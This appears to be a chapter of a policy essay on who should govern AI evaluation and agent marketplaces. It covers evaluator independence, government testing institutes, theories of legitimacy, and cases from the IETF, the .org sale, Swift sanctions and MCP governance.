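Payment also ties evaluators to developers. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and is paying for the work. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result. If all developers paid into a common fund, as brokers pay fees to FINRA, the host could assign evaluators instead of letting each company choose its own.

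Evaluators can face doubts about their independence even if they refuse developers' money. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of its personal ties to them. METR had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, the co-inventor of debate, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some critics object to links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

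The companies and safety officials answer that AI research has always been a small world, and that former employees know best how to test these models. They are probably right that banning all such ties would exclude many of the most capable people. A host could instead publish evaluators' jobs, investments and close family ties, and keep people off cases that involve a former employer for a year or two. Contractors from outside this circle are also available, but a manager at one of them, Booz Allen, says many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit things like how often a model writes insecure software.

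### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't sell models or need fees from developers. OpenAI wrote after the 2025 exercise that the British and American institutes could be particularly useful in making such tests easier to run and more standardized. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from several companies, so it could compare them under the same conditions.

The institute's weak point is access, which depends on the developers' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The interruption had ended by December 2026, when the institute reported on newer OpenAI models and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2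 Astra solve Zero Energy* and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But a host that developers can shut out has a reason to avoid upsetting them, much like an evaluator that needs its contract renewed. Only a legal duty to submit models would remove that reason, and the industry testing body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not create that duty.

Governments also have their own interests. An institute may want to keep a dangerous ability secret for national security, or may test foreign models more harshly than domestic ones. Alibaba would hardly give an unreleased model to an American agency, nor would OpenAI give one to a Chinese agency. Two institutes in different countries could instead agree on a sealed set of tests, each run it on public models, and exchange results before publishing. If one used a smaller testing budget or a more lenient judge for its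 own country's models, the two sets of scores would differ.

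## Why should those who did not write the rules accept them?

Even a testing host that treated every developer alike would be setting rules for companies and countries that had no part in writing them, as would the operators of most marketplaces. Participants in a privately run venue agreed to its terms when they signed up, but that agreement is a weak justification if a supplier would have lost half its customers by refusing. Political theorists, who have studied the same problem in governments, offer three other reasons to accept a rule.

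### A say, a fair procedure and good results

Two of the reasons come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote about the European Union in the 1990s. A rule has input legitimacy if the people bound by it had a say in it, directly or through representatives who listen to them. It has output legitimacy if it works well for them.

Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns how rule-makers behave between hearing people's views and producing a result. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. An accountable rule-maker has to explain its decisions and can face consequences for them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) connects this third ground with government "with the people", through consultation, alongside the older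 ideas of government by and for them.

Theorists often assume that having a say in the rules and getting good results can partly substitute for each other. People may accept a rule they had no part in making if it works, or a bad result if they voted for it. According to Schmidt and Wood, good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. A marketplace that published its logs and heard every appeal would still fail its buyers if the servers they ordered never arrived. But bad procedure can undermine both participation and results. Suppliers would distrust even a sound safety certificate if they learned that one developer's staff had drafted it in private.

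Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about citizens who elect governments. An agent venue has no electorate, so someone must first decide whose acceptance matters, and at least four groups have a claim to be included.

| Group | A say in the rules | Fair and open procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, such as the server buyer | A consumer body votes on the cancellation period | The buyer gets written reasons and can appeal | Offers suit the buyer, and refunds arrive |
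| Small developers | Votes do not depend on the size of the membership fee | Anyone can read the safety test and see how long approvals take | Their agents reach customers |
| Merchants | Sellers help choose the ranking criteria | The operator hears a seller before removing it | Sales more than cover the commission |
| Countries without a leading AI company | Their engineers or regulators help write the standards | The operator gives notice before cutting off their companies | Their companies keep access during a political dispute |

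Buyers and suppliers often want different rules. Suppose a longer cancellation period saves 1,000 buyers $50 a year each and costs 20 small suppliers $1,500 each. The buyers gain $50,000 and the suppliers lose $30,000, for a net gain of $20,000. But the suppliers can reasonably ask why they should pay for the buyers' savings, and the operator can't answer them just by pointing to the net gain.

Giving each group a say is also hard. Users are numerous, but each has too little at stake to attend meetings, so they need an organisation to represent them. Small developers understand the rules but can rarely spare an engineer to work on them. The eight companies with their own board seats in the Agentic AI Foundation are all American. A country without a leading AI company can still regulate its home market, as India and the EU do, but an operator might leave a small country rather than comply.

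### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, has tried harder than most such bodies to give outsiders a say. It has no members, anyone can join its mailing lists and working groups, and governments have no formal role.

Working groups decide by "rough consensus". The chair judges whether the group has dealt with the objections, and often asks people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without a count. The IETF's 2014 guide to consensus explains that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, if the group has answered every objection the hundred raised. Under this rule, the steel companies' 230 recruits would have achieved much less. But the rule gives the chair a lot of power, because the chair decides when an objection has been answered.

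The IETF uses a lottery to pick the people who choose its senior leaders. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the procedure. Each year, regular participants who aren't current leaders can volunteer for a nominating committee, and a random draw that anyone can check picks ten of them. The committee proposes one candidate for each open post, usually for a two-year term, and another body must confirm the choice.

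No more than two of the ten members of the IETF's committee may have the same employer. Without this limit, a company whose staff made up 30% of a large pool of volunteers would win at least six of the ten seats by chance about once every twenty years. Five companies with a common interest could still fill the committee, and the IETF relies on volunteers to be honest about whom they work for.

Participants can also remove a leader. Twenty people who qualify for the lottery, again with no more than two from one employer, can start the process by signing a petition. A second randomly chosen committee then investigates, and three-quarters of those voting must agree to the removal. *Recall Petition Submission* (2012), posted to the IETF mailing list, asked for the removal of an office-holder who had stopped taking part for over three months. The absence made this an easy case, but the high threshold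 would make it hard to remove someone whose decisions were merely unpopular.

The right to sign also depended on attending meetings, which favoured people with a travel budget. In *Revision of the Recall Initiation Model*, Moonesamy and Klensin (2019) proposed opening the procedure to remote participants. Since 2023 the IETF has counted online attendance.

### Who does the IETF's work

The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) studied its e-mails and drafts from 2000 to 2019, measuring people's influence by how much they connected others in the discussions. The most influential tenth of people sent almost 44% of the e-mails and wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts each year from 2010 to 2019.

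Drafts are only proposals. Working groups adopt about a fifth of them, and about three-quarters of those become published documents. Influence also seems to help drafts get adopted. Using only the authors' influence, Khare and colleagues' model distinguished adopted drafts from unadopted ones about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But influential authors also tend to have more experience, so they may simply write better drafts.

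Participants officially speak for themselves, but companies pay some of them to take part full-time. Of the 915 leading authors in 2015–2019, 342 came from ten organisations, and about 253 of those worked for the equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper. Bucknall and colleagues report that critics call this corporate capture. An engineer on the nominating committee can vote against their employer's interests, but the employer can stop paying for their travel.

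It is unclear whether this is improving. Khare and colleagues found that the network of discussions became less dependent on its most influential people. Removing the top 5% would have cut the largest connected group by more than half in 2000–2004, but by 2015–2019 the same cut would have required removing the top 15%. However, *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) found that people in senior positions send a disproportionate and growing share of the messages. Both findings could be true if more people now take part and those in senior positions also write more.

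The keenest people do much of the work in any voluntary organisation, but a more serious problem is that some people never join. Critics cited by Bucknall and colleagues say that the IETF's confrontational style keeps non-profits out. A shop owner who sells through an agent marketplace is even less likely to spend free time debating message formats. The lottery can pick only from people who already take part.

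### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit whose president appoints the chair of the IETF's nominating committee, also owns the registry for internet addresses ending in .org. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry held more than 10.5 million addresses, many belonging to charities, which feared higher prices, censorship and misuse of their data. A charity can change the company that sells it a .org address, but it can't take the address to another registry, because every such company depends on the same one.

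The sale needed the written consent of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names. Under its contract with the registry, ICANN could refuse only on reasonable grounds. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describe more than 30 letters, a protesters' petition and a public forum about the sale. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reports that Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process".

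Ethos responded by offering to limit price rises until 2027 and to set up a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to policies on censorship and data. ICANN's board was not satisfied, partly because the registry's board would have had to approve the council's members. ICANN also objected that the registry would take on $360 million of debt that would not benefit .org's users.

California's attorney general supervises non-profits based in the state, including ICANN. On 15 April 2020 he wrote to ICANN, urging it to reject the sale and promising "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. ICANN refused its consent on 30 April and described the letter as one factor among several.

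The objectors had failed a year earlier, when ICANN removed the limit on .org prices even though comments ran 3,252 to 6 against the change, according to IP Twins' *ORG* (2020). The two decisions differed in other ways, and online comments are a poor sample of opinion. But the contrast suggests that protest alone achieves little, and that the charities won in 2020 because bodies with legal power took their side. In 2022 an arbitration panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws by making the price decision too secretively, but the panel didn't restore the limit.

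Ethos said the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). It had some reason to complain, since ICANN had examined this sale more thoroughly than any before it, and a buyer needs to know what approval will depend on. The case was also awkward for other countries, because charities all over the world use .org but their governments had no power over ICANN comparable to that of one American state. Even so, the consent clause gave .org's users a protection that agent owners on Moltbook lacked when Meta bought the site.

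### Swift and the Iranian banks

Outside pressure helped .org's users, but it can also force a neutral body to exclude some of its users. Swift is a Belgian cooperative that banks own and use to send one another payment instructions. In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed a bill that could have led to sanctions on Swift and its directors. That March the EU barred services like Swift from dealing with Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and Swift disconnected those banks two days later.

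Votes in the cooperative could not have saved the banks, because Swift had to obey European law. The banks could only challenge the sanctions. In January 2013 Bank Mellat persuaded an EU court that its place on the sanctions list was unjustified, but the EU appealed and the bank stayed on the list. It won the appeal in February 2016, a month after the sanction had been lifted under a nuclear agreement with Iran.

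In 2018 even the EU's objection had little effect. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions, and the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. American officials warned that Swift could face sanctions itself. That November Swift suspended several Iranian banks, saying it was acting to protect the wider financial system. The European Commission called the decision regrettable, but the banks stayed suspended.

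Supporters of the sanctions can argue that elected governments imposed them for a serious purpose, which gives the exclusion more democratic backing than a decision by Swift's directors would have had. But the American government answered to neither the Iranian banks nor the Europeans who wanted to trade with them. The US Treasury made a similar threat in October 2026, when it told foreign banks that business with Iran could bring sanctions without notice, including restrictions on their dollar accounts, according to Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026). An agent marketplace owned by American developers would be at least as exposed to such pressure, however fair its rules were.

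### Can the freedom to leave replace a vote?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change it, for example by complaining or voting. The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because an operator listens more carefully to customers it might lose.

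Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most forceful critics. Public money covered its losses, and a marketplace with a rich parent company could similarly ignore lost commission. Large buyers would leave first because they can negotiate their own deals, and small ones would have to deal with the operator without them.

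Leaving also works badly when a venue's value depends on who else is there. Suppose 50 suppliers each earn $100,000 a year on a biased marketplace and would each earn $110,000 if they all moved to a fairer one. Suppose also that each supplier's earnings are proportional to the number of suppliers on its marketplace, because buyers follow them. A supplier that moved alone would earn $2,200 a year. Moving would raise a supplier's earnings only after 24 others had moved, so all 50 might stay even though they would all prefer the fairer marketplace. A vote would let them show that preference without anyone having to risk moving first.

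Suppliers could avoid the trap by selling on both marketplaces, and buyers' agents might make this easier by searching several at once. This would work only if the biased operator did not punish suppliers for listing elsewhere or stop them from taking their reviews with them.

Even governments can struggle to create an alternative. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction, involving medical goods, and closed in 2023.

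Copying an open protocol is much easier than building a new payment channel, and it has sometimes worked. In late 2014 leading contributors to Node.js, a widely used tool for running programs on servers, objected to one company's control over it and started their own version, io.js. The two projects reunited in 2015 under a new foundation that gave contributors more control. Leaving gave them more influence because many of the people who wrote the code left together, whereas a merchant who copied MCP's code would probably be alone.

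The IETF has struggled to move people even to its own replacement for an old protocol. Bucknall and colleagues note that IPv6, a newer version of the system that gives devices their internet addresses, became a standard in 1998 but still serves only about half of internet users. It doesn't work directly with the old version, so early adopters paid for the change before they saw much benefit. An unofficial copy of MCP could avoid much of this cost by staying compatible with the original, but its leaders would then have to follow many of the decisions that had made them leave.

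Bucknall and colleagues add that the freedom to copy mainly helps contributors, but decisions about critical infrastructure also affect people who have never written any of its code.

### Are expertise and good results enough?

In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that independent experts could legitimately set some rules, those that could make nearly everyone better off, but that elected politicians should decide when a rule would make one group worse off to benefit another. By this test, engineers can choose how an agent writes a delivery date, since almost any common format helps everyone. The cancellation period in the earlier example is different, because suppliers lose what buyers gain.

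Many technical decisions fall in between. In the MCP security dispute, for example, Anthropic spared the makers of existing servers work but left work to other companies. Bucknall and colleagues quote the internet scholar Laura DeNardis, who argues that if technical standards "make public interest decisions", it matters who sets them and how. MCP's stewards have said the protocol is becoming "critical infrastructure for AI".

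Defenders of expert control can point out that an open procedure doesn't guarantee good results. The IETF had standards for encrypted web pages by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use encryption by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and an American government mandate for the change. A few browser makers could push websites to encrypt, which the IETF's thousands of volunteers could not do, and MCP's leaders might have the same advantage.

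So far, MCP's record gives this argument only modest support. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of servers that use one of the protocol's methods for registering software so it can log in. The study found flaws in 96.6% of the servers it tested. MCP's leaders introduced a better method in November 2025, within a year of the protocol's launch, which is fast by the IETF's standards. But they kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. Bucknall and colleagues criticize who has a say and how leaders answer for their decisions, but they don't judge whether MCP's results are good overall.

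Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, so people who think expertise is enough often cite them. But central bankers usually serve fixed terms under goals that a parliament has set, and another body can refuse to reappoint them. This arrangement is closer to the IETF's fixed terms than to MCP's lifetime posts. Experts can make the daily decisions under either system, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone else should be able to replace them.

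While a protocol is young, its users can still switch to another, so its leaders have good reason to serve them well. Once everyone depends on it, switching is much harder, and users have a greater need for a say in how it is run. MCP's users may be unable to get one by then, because only its lead maintainers can propose a change to the rules that keep those maintainers in charge.
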